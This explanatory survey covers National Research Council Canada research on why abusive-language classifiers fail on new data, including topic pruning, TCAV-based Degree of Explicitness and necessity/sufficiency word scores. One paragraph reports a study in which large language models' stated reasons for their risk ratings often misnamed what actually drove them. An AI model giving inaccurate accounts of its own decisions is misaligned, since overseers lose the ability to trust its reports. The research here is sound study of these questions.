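# Explainability and generalization of text classifiers: research at the National Research Council Canada

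## The research group and the problem of classifiers that fail on new data

An abusive language classifier is a machine learning model that sorts texts into abusive and harmless ones. It learns the difference from examples that people have labelled. Online platforms use such classifiers to moderate posts and comments, which are too numerous for human moderators to read. A classifier that scores well on text resembling its training examples may still miss much of the abuse on another website and flag harmless remarks there. Since 2020, a small group at the National Research Council Canada has studied why this happens and built explanation methods (ways of finding out what a classifier has learned) to expose and fix the failures.

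The National Research Council of Canada is a research agency of the Canadian government. It dates from 1916 and reports to Parliament through the Minister of Industry, according to its *Introduction to Info Source*. Isar Nejadgholi is a senior researcher in the Text Analytics team of the council's Digital Technologies Research Centre and works on the explainability, fairness and safety of machine learning models, according to her council staff page, *Isar Nejadgholi*. The centre had 183 staff in March 2024. The council's *Evaluation of the Digital Technologies Research Centre* (2025) found that the Text Analytics team's papers drew 3.57 times as many citations as similar papers worldwide, the highest ratio among the centre's nine research teams.

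Nejadgholi's regular co-authors in this work are Svetlana Kiritchenko, Kathleen Fraser and Esma Balkır. The group began by asking what in the training data makes a classifier fail on new data. Their best-known paper, from 2022, measures whether a classifier recognises indirectly expressed abuse. They later moved on to large language models, partly for the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

### From a text to a label

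Most of the classifiers in this research start from BERT or RoBERTa, two closely related language models that learned general patterns of English by filling in hidden words in large amounts of text. To turn one of these models into a classifier, researchers add a small output layer and continue training on labelled examples, which they call fine-tuning.

The model cuts a text into words and word fragments and puts a special marker at the front. Each piece gets a list of numbers, which the model revises layer by layer in the light of the pieces around it. At the last layer, the marker's list serves as a summary of the whole text. This is the text's representation, and in the standard size of BERT it has 768 numbers. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, write the remaining steps out. If h is the representation, the output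 layer computes a raw score for each class,

z = Wh + b,

where W and b are numbers that the model learned in fine-tuning. A second formula turns the raw scores into probabilities:

p(abusive) = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂)).

With raw scores of 2 for "abusive" and 0 for "harmless", the probability of abuse is 0.88. The label then depends on a threshold, usually 0.5.

This research repeatedly uses F1 and macro-averaged F1 to measure the quality of classifiers. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of flagged texts that are abusive and recall is the share of abusive texts that the classifier flags. For example, if a test set holds 100 abusive texts and a classifier flags 80 texts, 60 of them correctly, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and F1 is 0.67. Macro-averaged F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the abusive and harmless classes.

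AUC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen abusive text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026), in *xList-Hate*, prefer AUC for tests on new data because a developer can always reset the threshold with a few local examples.

Abuse can be explicit or implicit. "You are an idiot, go away" is explicit because the insult is in the wording. "Some people should leave football commentary to the men" is implicit. It has no rude words, and a reader has to know the stereotype to see the slight. Many researchers, including Yin and Zubiaga (2022) in *Hidden behind the obvious*, use a cruder test that counts abuse as explicit if it contains a slur or swear word from a list.

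Explanations of a classifier also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one prediction, for instance by showing that the word "idiot" pushed a comment over the threshold. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all inputs, such as a general tendency to score texts higher when they mention a religion. A moderator handling an appeal needs a local explanation, while a developer wondering whether the model will work on another platform needs a global one.

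### Why abuse datasets disagree

Online abuse has no agreed definition. Girón and colleagues compared the definitions of hate speech used by international bodies and large platforms and found that they shared a common core, hostility towards a protected group, but otherwise varied considerably. Legal definitions, for example, tend to stress incitement to violence and give less weight to milder discriminatory talk. These differences carry over into datasets. In the Wikipedia Detox dataset (the Wiki dataset), "toxic" means rude, hateful, aggressive, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that a person would probably leave the conversation. In a well-known Twitter dataset by Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy, a tweet is sexist or racist if, among other things, it uses a slur, misrepresents a minority or defends sexism or xenophobia. The remark about football commentary is sexist by the Twitter definition,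 but it is much less clear whether it would make anyone leave a Wikipedia discussion.

The way researchers collect texts adds to the disagreement. Abuse is rare, between 0.1% and 3% of randomly collected tweets by one estimate, so a random sample would give a classifier very few abusive examples to learn from. Dataset builders therefore search for abuse, and how they search affects what the dataset contains. Waseem and Hovy searched for slurs and for terms that often appear in hateful tweets, and ended up with many tweets about women in sports. Searching also makes the share of hateful texts more or less arbitrary. Among the sixteen datasets in *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026), it ranges from 12% in one English dataset to 59% in another.

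Researchers usually set aside part of a dataset for testing and train on the rest. Both parts therefore share the same definition of abuse, search terms and topics. If nearly every tweet about women's football in the data is sexist, a classifier can learn "women's football means sexism" and still score well on the test part. Only a test on somebody else's data will show the mistake. Yin and Zubiaga report that macro-averaged F1 most commonly falls by 20 to 40 points out of 100 in such tests.

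### The 2020 study of Wikipedia and Twitter

In *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020) distinguished two causes of failure on new data. Task formulation bias is a mismatch in definitions between training and test data, and selection bias is a mismatch in topics or in the proportion of abusive texts.

Their training data were the Wiki dataset's roughly 160,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Ten crowd workers judged each comment, and 15,362 of the comments were toxic. They tested on tweets from two other datasets. The Founta dataset, a crowd-labelled collection named after its first author, supplied 27,150 abusive tweets (strongly rude or hurtful language in general), 4,965 hateful tweets (hatred or insults aimed at a person or group) and 53,851 normal ones. The Waseem and Hovy dataset supplied 3,430 sexist and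 1,976 racist tweets.

Before training anything, they looked at what the Wikipedia comments were about. They used a topic model, an algorithm that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and needs no labels to do so. After trying between 10 and 30 topics they settled on 20, the number that gave the most coherent word groups, and assigned each comment to its most probable topic. Then they read the ten top words of each topic and sorted the topics by hand into three categories:

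- Two general topics, with top words such as "think", "time" and "life", covered 26% of the comments.
- Seven topics of profanity, personal attacks or identity groups covered 20%.
- Eleven topics about the running of Wikipedia, with words such as "edit", "delete" and "template", covered 54% of the comments but only 18% of the toxic ones.

A BERT classifier trained on all the comments reached a macro-averaged F1 of 0.89 on both the Twitter data and Wikipedia's own test set, but it generalized poorly to some kinds of offensive tweets. It detected 94% of the generally abusive tweets, 62% of the hateful ones, 35% of the racist ones and 26% of the sexist ones. The overall score was still high because generally abusive tweets made up 72% of the offensive tweets in the test.

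Definitions explain part of the pattern, since "toxic" on Wikipedia and "abusive" in the Founta dataset mean nearly the same thing. Swear words probably explain another part. One of the 20 topics consisted almost entirely of profanity, and the classifier caught 99% or 100% of the tweets in each offensive class within that topic. But it got only 26% of the topic's few normal tweets right, so it mostly treated harmless swearing as abuse. Yin and Zubiaga's later word counts fit this explanation. In the Founta dataset, 46% of the hateful tweets contain no slur or swear word from their lists, compared with 13% of the generally abusive ones.

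The usual first remedy is to rebalance the classes. The Wiki dataset has nearly ten normal comments for every toxic one, and a model trained on such data tends to label text as normal. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko kept all the toxic comments and varied the number of normal ones. With fewer normal comments in training, the classifier caught more abuse but also flagged more harmless tweets. In effect, rebalancing made it more likely to label text as toxic, but no better at telling toxic text from normal text. Macro-averaged F1 barely changed, at 0.896 with equal classes and 0.899 with the original ratio, because the gain on one class cancelled the loss on the other. That average therefore doesn't show how differently the two classifiers would treat users. With equal class sizes, training on 30,000 comments gave the same accuracies as training on 10,000.

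When the researchers trained a classifier only on comments from the Wikipedia topics, it flagged a large share of normal tweets as toxic. It had apparently learned to associate harmless text with article editing, which ordinary tweets don't discuss. The researchers therefore made two versions of the training data. They removed only the harmless comments on the Wikipedia topics from one, and all comments on those topics from the other.

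| Test data | All training comments | Without harmless comments on Wikipedia topics | Without any comments on Wikipedia topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive tweets (accuracy) | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Hateful tweets (accuracy) | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Racist tweets (accuracy) | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Sexist tweets (accuracy) | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Normal tweets (accuracy) | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| All tweets (macro-averaged F1) | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
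| Wikipedia test set (macro-averaged F1) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Removing only the harmless comments raised accuracy on every class of tweet. Removing everything on those topics discarded 54% of the data without hurting performance on Wikipedia itself, and it slightly improved results on Twitter, except on racist tweets. This cruder method needs no labels, so a team building a new dataset could drop the unhelpful topics first and pay annotators only for the rest.

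The gains are small, though. Removing harmless comments also changes the class ratio, which on its own would be expected to raise accuracy on abuse. The evidence that topic pruning does more than rebalance the classes is that accuracy on normal tweets also rose, but only from 0.96 to 0.97. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko averaged several of their other experiments over five runs but report no repeats for this one, so some of that increase could be chance variation between training runs.

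The sorting of topics was also a matter of judgement. One topic has "editor", "admin" and "wikipedia" among its top words, but the researchers grouped it with the offensive topics because it also has words like "attack". They tested pruning on only one training set, where the irrelevant material was unusually easy to spot. A dataset collected from Twitter would have no such distinct set of editing terms to remove. Pruning also can do little about differences in definitions. The best version of the classifier still missed 70% of the sexist tweets and 60% of the racist ones.

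### The same gap in newer models

Larger models have since narrowed the gap without closing it. Girón and colleagues fine-tuned several models on one hate speech dataset, HateXplain, and tested them on four others. BERT's AUC fell from 0.866 on HateXplain's own test set to an average of 0.688 on the other datasets, and RoBERTa's fell from 0.873 to 0.709. A 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, small by current standards, fell only from 0.921 to 0.884. But a Mistral model six times as large dropped from 0.924 to 0.658, though it stayed at about 0.91 when trained on a broader dataset, Measuring Hate Speech. The choice of training data still matters a great deal, as it did in 2020.

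Ready-made detectors also perform unevenly across datasets. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, and got an F1 of 0.853 on a benchmark of machine-written hate speech but 0.555 on Measuring Hate Speech. Ren and colleagues, who cite the 2020 study for its account of the causes, trained a multilingual BERT on one English dataset and saw macro-averaged F1 fall from 0.795 to 0.431 on another. They attribute most of the drop to different annotation standards, since the second dataset includes a lot of indirect discrimination without profanity. That may be right, but 88% of its English texts count as offensive, against about a third in the training data, and such an imbalanced test set can lower the score by itself.

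Real platforms have the opposite imbalance, with far more normal posts than abusive ones, and this makes false flags a bigger problem. If the 2020 classifier kept its accuracies of 0.94 on abusive and 0.96 on normal tweets, then in a set of 10,000 tweets, 100 of them abusive, it would correctly flag 94 and wrongly flag 396. About four out of five flags would be mistakes. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that systematic biases in the usual evaluation datasets leave it unclear how well detection models work in practice. They therefore built a global hate speech dataset that represents one day of Twitter.

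Implicit abuse remains the hardest case. According to *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025), BERT-type models clearly separate explicit hate from harmless text in their internal representations, but mix implicit hate in with the harmless text.

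## Measuring whether a classifier recognises implicit abuse

The 2020 study found that explicit abuse carries over to new data better than other kinds. In *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022) looked for a way to measure whether a trained classifier connects a given concept, such as implicit anti-Asian abuse, with the label "abusive". They also asked whether developers could use this measurement to choose which new texts to add to the training data. Their test case was the COVID-19 pandemic, which brought a wave of hostility towards East Asian people and new words, such as "wuhanvirus", that were not in older classifiers' training data.

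### Older classifiers and a new kind of abuse

The researchers used two datasets of tweets about the pandemic. The first, EA, comes from *Detecting East Asian Prejudice on Social Media* (Vidgen, Botelho and colleagues, 2020). It contains 20,000 labelled tweets from January to March 2020. Half came from a random sample, and half contained one of 97 hashtags that at least one annotator had judged negative towards East Asia. About a fifth of the tweets are hostile. Criticism is a separate class that doesn't count as abuse, but the difference between criticism and hostility is small. For example, a tweet stating that the Chinese Communist Party hid information is criticism, but one stating that it is just like the party to hide information is hostility.

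The second dataset, COVID-HATE (CH), comes from *Racism is a Virus* by He, Ziems and colleagues (2020). They searched for tweets with 42 keywords, including slurs and hashtags like #KungFlu, and deliberately over-sampled hateful terms and terms of support for Asians. In a later, larger version of the dataset, the two annotators agreed on only 68% of the tweets, and the researchers dropped the rest. The 2022 study used 2,319 labelled tweets, 43% of them hateful.

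Neither dataset had labels separating explicit from implicit abuse, so Nejadgholi and colleagues added them by hand to CH and to EA's development set, the portion kept aside for tuning. They called a tweet explicit if its profanity, insults or rudeness would reveal the abuse to someone who knew nothing about the pandemic. By this rule, 85% of the abusive tweets in CH were explicit, against 8% in EA. One of the implicit tweets reads "it is not covid 19 but wuhanvirus".

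They then trained RoBERTa classifiers on the pruned Wiki dataset from the 2020 study, on Founta, and on EA and CH themselves. Another classifier, Wiki-exp, was trained with 1,294 explicitly toxic Wikipedia comments as its only examples of abuse.

| Training data | F1 on EA | F1 on CH | AUC on EA | AUC on CH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Wiki-exp | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
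| Founta | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| CH | 0.62 | – | 0.86 | – |
| EA | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.82 |

These F1 scores appear to cover only the abusive class, unlike the macro averages in the 2020 study. The Wiki classifier's F1 score of 0.27 on EA matches a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.21, so it missed about four out of five abusive tweets.

However, the contrast between F1 scores of 0.27 on EA and 0.69 on CH overstates the effect of explicitness, because F1 depends on how common abuse is in the test data. Flagging every tweet would give an F1 of 0.32 on EA and 0.60 on CH, so the Wiki classifier did worse on EA than blanket flagging. AUC doesn't depend on the class ratio, and it shows a smaller gap, with 0.64 on EA and 0.74 on CH.

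Vocabulary also matters. The classifier trained on CH had few training tweets, most of them explicit, but still reached 0.62 on EA. The lists of the 100 most frequent words in EA's and CH's abusive texts have 50 words in common, about a third of them related to the pandemic. EA's list shares no swear words with Wiki's or Founta's.

### From example texts to a TCAV score

Testing a classifier separately on implicit and explicit abuse normally requires a large labelled test set of each. The group wanted a method that needed only about 100 examples, so it adapted one from computer vision. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which can test, for example, whether an image classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras. A user collects pictures of striped things, and the method finds a direction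 in the network's internal representations that corresponds to "striped". It then checks whether a small step in that direction makes the label "zebra" more likely.

The version for text works as follows:

1. Choose 100 example texts for a concept. For explicit anti-Asian abuse, the group took 14 tweets from EA and 86 from CH.
2. Run each example through the classifier and store its representation r.
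3. Draw five of the 100 examples at random and average them: v = (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄ + r₅) / 5. The result is one concept activation vector (CAV). Repeat this until there are 1,000 vectors.
4. Take 2,000 random tweets. For each one, with representation h, work out how fast the raw score for "abusive", z, changes when h moves slightly in the direction of v. This is the directional derivative, S(h) = lim [z(h + εv) − z(h)] / ε as ε shrinks to zero, which equals ∇z(h) · v.
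5. Count the tweets for which S(h) is positive and divide by 2,000. This share is the TCAV score of v. The score of the concept is the average over all 1,000 vectors.

The gradient ∇z(h) in step 4 lists how strongly z responds to each of the 768 numbers in h. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products.

Nejadgholi and colleagues ran this for six concepts. Two were controls, one made of random tweets and the other of harmless tweets about COVID-19.

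| Classifier | Random tweets | COVID-19 | Explicit anti-Asian abuse | Implicit abuse from EA | Implicit abuse from CH | Generic hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Wiki-exp | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Founta | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| CH | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | 0.35 | – | 0.21 |
| EA | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.00 |

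These scores fit the F1 scores. Classifiers from before the pandemic respond strongly to explicit anti-Asian abuse and weakly or not at all to the implicit kind, and only the EA classifier responds to both. Most of the explicit examples and one of the implicit sets come from CH, so comparing the Wiki classifier's 0.96 and 0.32 is close to a comparison within one dataset, unlike comparing the F1 scores for EA and CH. The EA classifier, trained only on the new material, scores 0.00 on generic hate (last column), so it seems to have learned hostility to East Asia rather than hatred in general.

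The researchers count a classifier as sensitive to a concept if its average score differs significantly from the score for random tweets (p < 0.001 in a t-test). They don't count the Wiki classifier as sensitive, which is puzzling given its average of 0.32. With 1,000 vectors and a standard deviation of 0.44, that average is about 23 standard errors from zero. The vectors reuse the same 100 examples, so the certainty is lower than this figure implies, but "weak recognition" still seems a better description than "none".

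Step 3 differs from the original method, in which Kim and colleagues train a linear classifier to separate the concept's examples from random ones and take the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The group tried this, but the results varied so much with the choice of random texts that they were not reproducible. Averaging needs no random texts and gave steadier scores. It also changes what the vector means, as discussed below.

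### A score for single texts

A TCAV score describes a whole concept, but a developer choosing training examples needs a score for each text. The group devised the Degree of Explicitness (DoE) to provide one. It tests whether the TCAV score stays high when a new text is added to a set of explicitly abusive ones. Each vector is now the average of three representations, two from known explicit examples and one from the new text. The DoE is the average TCAV score of these vectors.

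As a toy example, suppose each text is represented by two numbers and the gradient is (1, −0.5) for every input. Let the two explicit examples be (2, 1) and (1.6, 0.8). If the new text is (1.8, 1), the average of the three is about (1.8, 0.93), and its product with the gradient is 1.8 − 0.47 = 1.33. The derivative is positive, so the score stays at 1. If the new text is (−4, 1), the average is about (−0.13, 0.93) and the product is −0.13 − 0.47 = −0.6. The derivative is negative, so the score falls to 0. In practice the calculation covers many pairs of explicit examples, and the DoE can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

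The group checked the measure on the tweets they had labelled by hand. DoE scores were distributed differently for implicit and explicit abuse, but the classifier's confidence in its labels had nearly the same distribution for both.

### Retraining with the selected texts

To test DoE in practice, Nejadgholi and colleagues used it to update the Wiki classifier. They scored all 16,000 tweets in EA's training set, added those with the lowest DoE to the Wiki training data, and retrained the classifier. They varied the number of added tweets from 1,000 to 6,000. For comparison, they did the same with the tweets on which the classifier was least confident, a standard way to choose examples for labelling. They also trained a classifier on Wiki plus the whole EA training set.

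| Added to the Wiki training data | F1 on EA | AUC on EA | F1 on CH | F1 on Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| 3,000 tweets with lowest DoE | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 4,000 tweets with lowest confidence | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| All 16,000 tweets | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

With DoE the classifier learned more about the new abuse from fewer tweets, and lost nothing on Wikipedia comments.

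The EA scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers appear to have used the EA test set itself, rather than separate data, to choose how many tweets to add. The scores of 0.61 and 0.54 are each the best of six attempts. Both methods had this advantage, though, and DoE also scored higher at every other size except 5,000, where the two were about equal. DoE's lead over the classifier trained on the full training set is less certain, since that classifier had only one attempt and the difference in F1 is three points.

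Adding all the data was surprisingly worse than adding a fifth of it, and even more surprisingly, a classifier trained on EA alone reached 0.74. The likely reason is that the datasets define harmful text differently. EA counts a rude tweet as harmless if it isn't hateful towards Asians, but the Wiki dataset would count the same rudeness as toxic, so a classifier trained on both gets contradictory labels.

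DoE avoids much of this clash, as the study's appendices show. The group sorted EA's training tweets by DoE and looked at how the original classifiers had labelled them. The classifiers took tweets with low DoE to be harmless, which was right for many of them but wrong for the abusive ones. The selected tweets therefore contain implicit abuse that is new to the classifier, along with harmless tweets that it already handles correctly. They contain few of the rude but "harmless" tweets that contradict its earlier training. Classifiers updated with DoE caught considerably more abuse than those updated by confidence, but they were less precise because they also flagged more harmless tweets. Nejadgholi and colleagues argue that recall matters more when human moderators check the flagged posts, which is reasonable as long as the moderators can keep up.

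*KTCR* (2024, revised 2025), short for "Knowledge Transfer driven Concept Refinement", builds directly on this work and also starts from the EA tweets with the lowest DoE. It then splits these tweets by label, using the hateful ones as examples of the concept and the harmless ones as the "random" set to contrast them with. The need for this split confirms that DoE alone can't pick out implicit abuse. It is hard to judge how much the method improves on the 2022 results, because *KTCR* reports macro-averaged F1 but takes its comparison figures from the 2022 study, whose F1 scores seem to leave out the harmless class. Harmless text is usually easier to classify, so including it tends to raise the average.

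### What an averaged vector measures

There is a more basic question about what these scores add to the classifier's own output. Suppose that the raw score is a plain weighted sum, z = w · h + b. The gradient is then w for every input, and the directional derivative becomes

S = w · v = (average raw score of the five examples) − b.

The 2,000 random tweets drop out of the calculation. A vector scores 1 if its five examples have an average raw score above b, and 0 otherwise. In the toy example, multiplying each text by the gradient gives 1.5 and 1.2 for the two explicit texts, and 1.3 and −4.5 for the new ones. Averaging the two explicit products with one of the new ones gives 1.33 or −0.6, as before.

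The real classifiers seem to come close to this simple case. If every vector scored 0 or 1, an average of 0.32 would have a standard deviation of 0.47, and the reported one is 0.44. Most of the other intermediate scores show a similar spread. The researchers also found that the choice of input tweets mattered little. So the TCAV score here probably measures little more than how often the classifier already rates a handful of the examples as abusive. A developer could learn much the same by running the 100 examples through the classifier and reading the labels.

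The argument also applies to DoE. In the simple case, DoE can only rise as the new text's raw score for abuse rises, so the texts with the lowest DoE are the ones the classifier scores as most clearly harmless. That would produce the pattern in the appendix. It would also explain why confidence failed to separate implicit from explicit abuse, because a classifier can label one text harmless and another abusive with equal confidence. Retraining on the 3,000 tweets with the lowest predicted probability of abuse would test this, but the study doesn't include that comparison, or one with 3,000 random tweets. If the simpler selection worked equally well, the practical advice would still hold, but the concept vectors would have contributed nothing to it.

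The zeros in the table need careful interpretation for a related reason. Kim and colleagues treat 0.5 as the neutral score, since a meaningless direction should raise the label's score about half the time. By that standard, 0.00 for random tweets means that a step towards ordinary text lowers the abuse score for practically every input. This makes sense for an averaged vector, which contains everything its examples share, including the features of ordinary tweets. A separator trained to distinguish concept examples from random ones removes most of those ordinary features, because both sets have them.

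The group's later papers suggest the same. *Towards Procedural Fairness* (Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues, 2022) again uses averages as vectors, this time of 50 texts, and random tweets again score 0 for all six types of toxicity. *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2023) returns to a trained separator and adds a version of the score that measures the size of the effect. In that paper, random concepts score between 0.5 and 0.7 on average.

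A classifier can therefore score 0.00 for implicit abuse and still have learned something about it. The Wiki classifier's AUC on EA was 0.64, better than chance. If 8% of the abusive test tweets were explicit and the classifier ranked all of those perfectly, it would need an AUC of about 0.61 on the implicit ones to reach 0.64. It apparently gives implicit abuse slightly higher scores than harmless text, but not high enough to show up in an averaged vector.

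### How reliable are concept vectors?

In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) examined the instability that led the group to move away from the original method. They proved under mild assumptions that the variance of a trained vector shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. Their experiments on images, tables and text, including a BERT sentiment classifier, were consistent with this. In most settings, however, the variance of the TCAV scores stayed about the same however large N became. The score depends only on the sign of each derivative, which a slight change in the vector can flip when the derivative is near zero. In a nearly linear classifier, almost all inputs would flip together, which may be why the group's first results were so erratic.

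Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging the scores of many runs, each with a modest number of random examples. They prefer to compute the vector as a difference of means, the average of the concept's examples minus the average of the random ones. This was the most stable option for a given amount of computing. For text classifiers, it would also be as simple as the group's averaging while removing what all tweets share.

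Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, argue against splitting the examples over many runs and would instead use all of them to compute one vector. They would also replace the 0 or 1 that each input contributes with Φ(αS), where S is the derivative, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and α sets how steeply it rises. A derivative far from zero still counts as nearly 0 or 1, but one close to zero counts as about a half. With a suitable α, the result can be read as the probability that the concept raises the classifier's score. Their experiments used photographs of birds, so the advice needs testing on text. But the change would help with TCAV scores like 0.32, which could now reflect either a weak influence or an unstable one.

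More data can't establish which concept a vector represents. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) showed with image models that a vector trained on one concept can also encode related ones, so a vector for "striped" may partly mean "red". They also found that the choice of contrasting examples can substantially change a vector's meaning, and that vectors for the same concept in different layers don't have equivalent effects. They recommend testing several layers and checking how related concepts overlap. The 2022 study used only the final representation, and its examples of explicit anti-Asian abuse mix profanity, racism and the pandemic, so the Wiki classifier's 0.96 may mostly reflect the profanity. Using a set of profane tweets unrelated to Asia would be a simple way to check this.

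## Testing whether a classifier relies too much on a word or a concept

In three further studies from 2022 and 2023, the group mostly replaced real tweets, which mix several features, with short made-up sentences that vary one feature at a time. They used these sentences to find over-reliance, such as a classifier flagging a text because it contains the word "Muslims", regardless of the rest of the sentence.

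### Necessity and sufficiency of single words

Many explanation methods give each word one score for its importance to a prediction. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of importance. A word is necessary if replacing it would probably change the prediction, and sufficient if the prediction would probably stay the same when the words around it changed. In "I hate women", the word "women" should be fairly necessary for the label "hateful", since "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech. But it should not be sufficient, because merely mentioning women is harmless.

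The method estimates both scores for each word in a text that the classifier has flagged:

1. Mask a random subset of the words. For necessity, the subset always includes the word in question. For sufficiency, it never does.
2. Let a language model fill each gap with new text, and repeat this until there are about 100 versions for each score.
3. Run the classifier on all the versions.
4. For necessity, take the weighted share of versions in which the prediction changes. A version with k replaced words has weight 1/k, so a version that replaces only the word in question counts most.
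5. For sufficiency, take the weighted average of the predictions and subtract a baseline. A version that keeps m of the original words has weight 1/m, since any of those words could be responsible for the result.

Suppose a classifier flags "I hate women" but not "I hate surprises" (one word replaced) or "I love mornings" (two words replaced). It still flags "We hate them" (two words replaced). The necessity of "women" is then (1 × 1 + ½ × 1 + ½ × 0) / (1 + ½ + ½) = 0.75.

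The language model is a version of GPT-2 that the group trained on about 130,000 harmless texts from Wikipedia, Twitter, Reddit and news sites. They chose harmless texts because a model trained on all kinds of text might put an insult next to "women", and the classifier would then be right to flag the result. The group filled the gaps with real words because a classifier may react to the oddness of a text with gaps. When they left the mask symbols in place instead, the overall pattern stayed the same and sufficiency hardly changed, but necessity fell, in one case from 0.54 to 0.19.

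The test sentences came from *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a suite of 3,728 short texts in 29 tests. The tests draw on earlier research and on interviews with 21 staff members of organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen tests contain hate speech against seven protected groups. The other eleven contain non-hateful texts that resemble it, such as "I love immigrants" or "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting". These contrasts expose classifiers that rely on crude rules. Perspective, a commercial classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, got only 18% of the "stop calling" cases right. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) offers similar tests in ten languages.

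Balkır and colleagues trained six BERT classifiers. On each of three datasets, they trained one to detect hate speech and another to detect abuse in general. They calculated necessity and sufficiency for "women" and "Muslims" in 120 explicitly hateful sentences. They also counted how many neutral or positive sentences about each group the classifiers flagged.

| Classifier | Women: necessity | Women: sufficiency | Women: harmless mentions flagged | Muslims: necessity | Muslims: sufficiency | Muslims: harmless mentions flagged |
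|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.82 | 0.29 | 2% | 0.89 | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.54 | 0.34 | 2% | 0.65 | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.58 | 0.21 | 2% | 0.91 | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.82 | 0.43 | 31% | 0.83 | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.96 | 0.71 | 36% | 0.97 | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.82 | 0.64 | 42% | 0.82 | 0.88 | 96% |

For the Founta hate classifier, the word "Muslims" is nearly enough by itself to trigger a flag, but "women" is not. Sufficiency predicts false flags well, with a rank correlation of 0.98 across the twelve combinations of classifier and group. This is partly expected, because keeping "Muslims" and surrounding it with harmless text is nearly the same test as giving the classifier harmless sentences about Muslims. The method is therefore most useful for words that no test suite covers.

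SHAP and LIME, two older methods, did less well. SHAP estimates a word's average effect on the score over many combinations of the other words. LIME removes words at random and fits a simple weighted sum to the classifier's outputs. SHAP gave "Muslims" nearly the same importance in the Founta and Davidson abuse classifiers (0.39 and 0.37), but the Founta classifier flagged 78% of harmless mentions and the Davidson classifier 22%. LIME gave the word a score of about zero in the Davidson hate classifier, which also flagged 78% of harmless mentions. SHAP still tracked false flags fairly well over all twelve combinations, with a rank correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.60 for LIME.

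The evidence on necessity is weaker. The researchers expected group names to be less necessary for the abuse classifiers, since abuse needn't target a protected group. This held in five of six comparisons, all except "women" in the Davidson classifiers. They also expected classifiers with low necessity to wrongly flag abuse aimed at other targets. The Founta abuse classifier fits this expectation, since it had the lowest necessity for both groups and flagged 37% of complaints about objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower". But the study also counts flagging "You make me sick" as an error, though a classifier for general abuse arguably should flag it. The study tested only two groups and six classifiers, each trained once, so these patterns may not hold elsewhere.

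Researchers can also use necessity and sufficiency to test the explanations that large language models give for their own decisions. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) had eight configurations of Claude, GPT and Gemini models rate the risk of prompts and name the three features that influenced each rating most. They then removed parts of the prompts to measure each feature's actual influence. The models cited jailbreak attempts most often, but harmful requests affected the ratings more. In 26% of responses, a feature the model hadn't named was more necessary than one it had named.

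### Procedural fairness and sentiment

Fairness tests usually compare outcomes, such as error rates for different groups. Procedural fairness is about how a classifier reaches its decisions. In *Towards Procedural Fairness*, Nejadgholi and colleagues call a classifier unfair if it ignores a feature for some groups or gives it too much weight. They chose sentiment as the feature. No single word stands for sentiment, so they used TCAV instead of word scores.

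The researchers tested a publicly available RoBERTa classifier trained on 1.8 million comments from news sites. It has separate labels for toxicity, insults, threats, identity attacks, obscenity and sexually explicit text. To try to make its outcomes fair, its developers had trained it to predict which groups a comment mentions as well as whether the comment is toxic.

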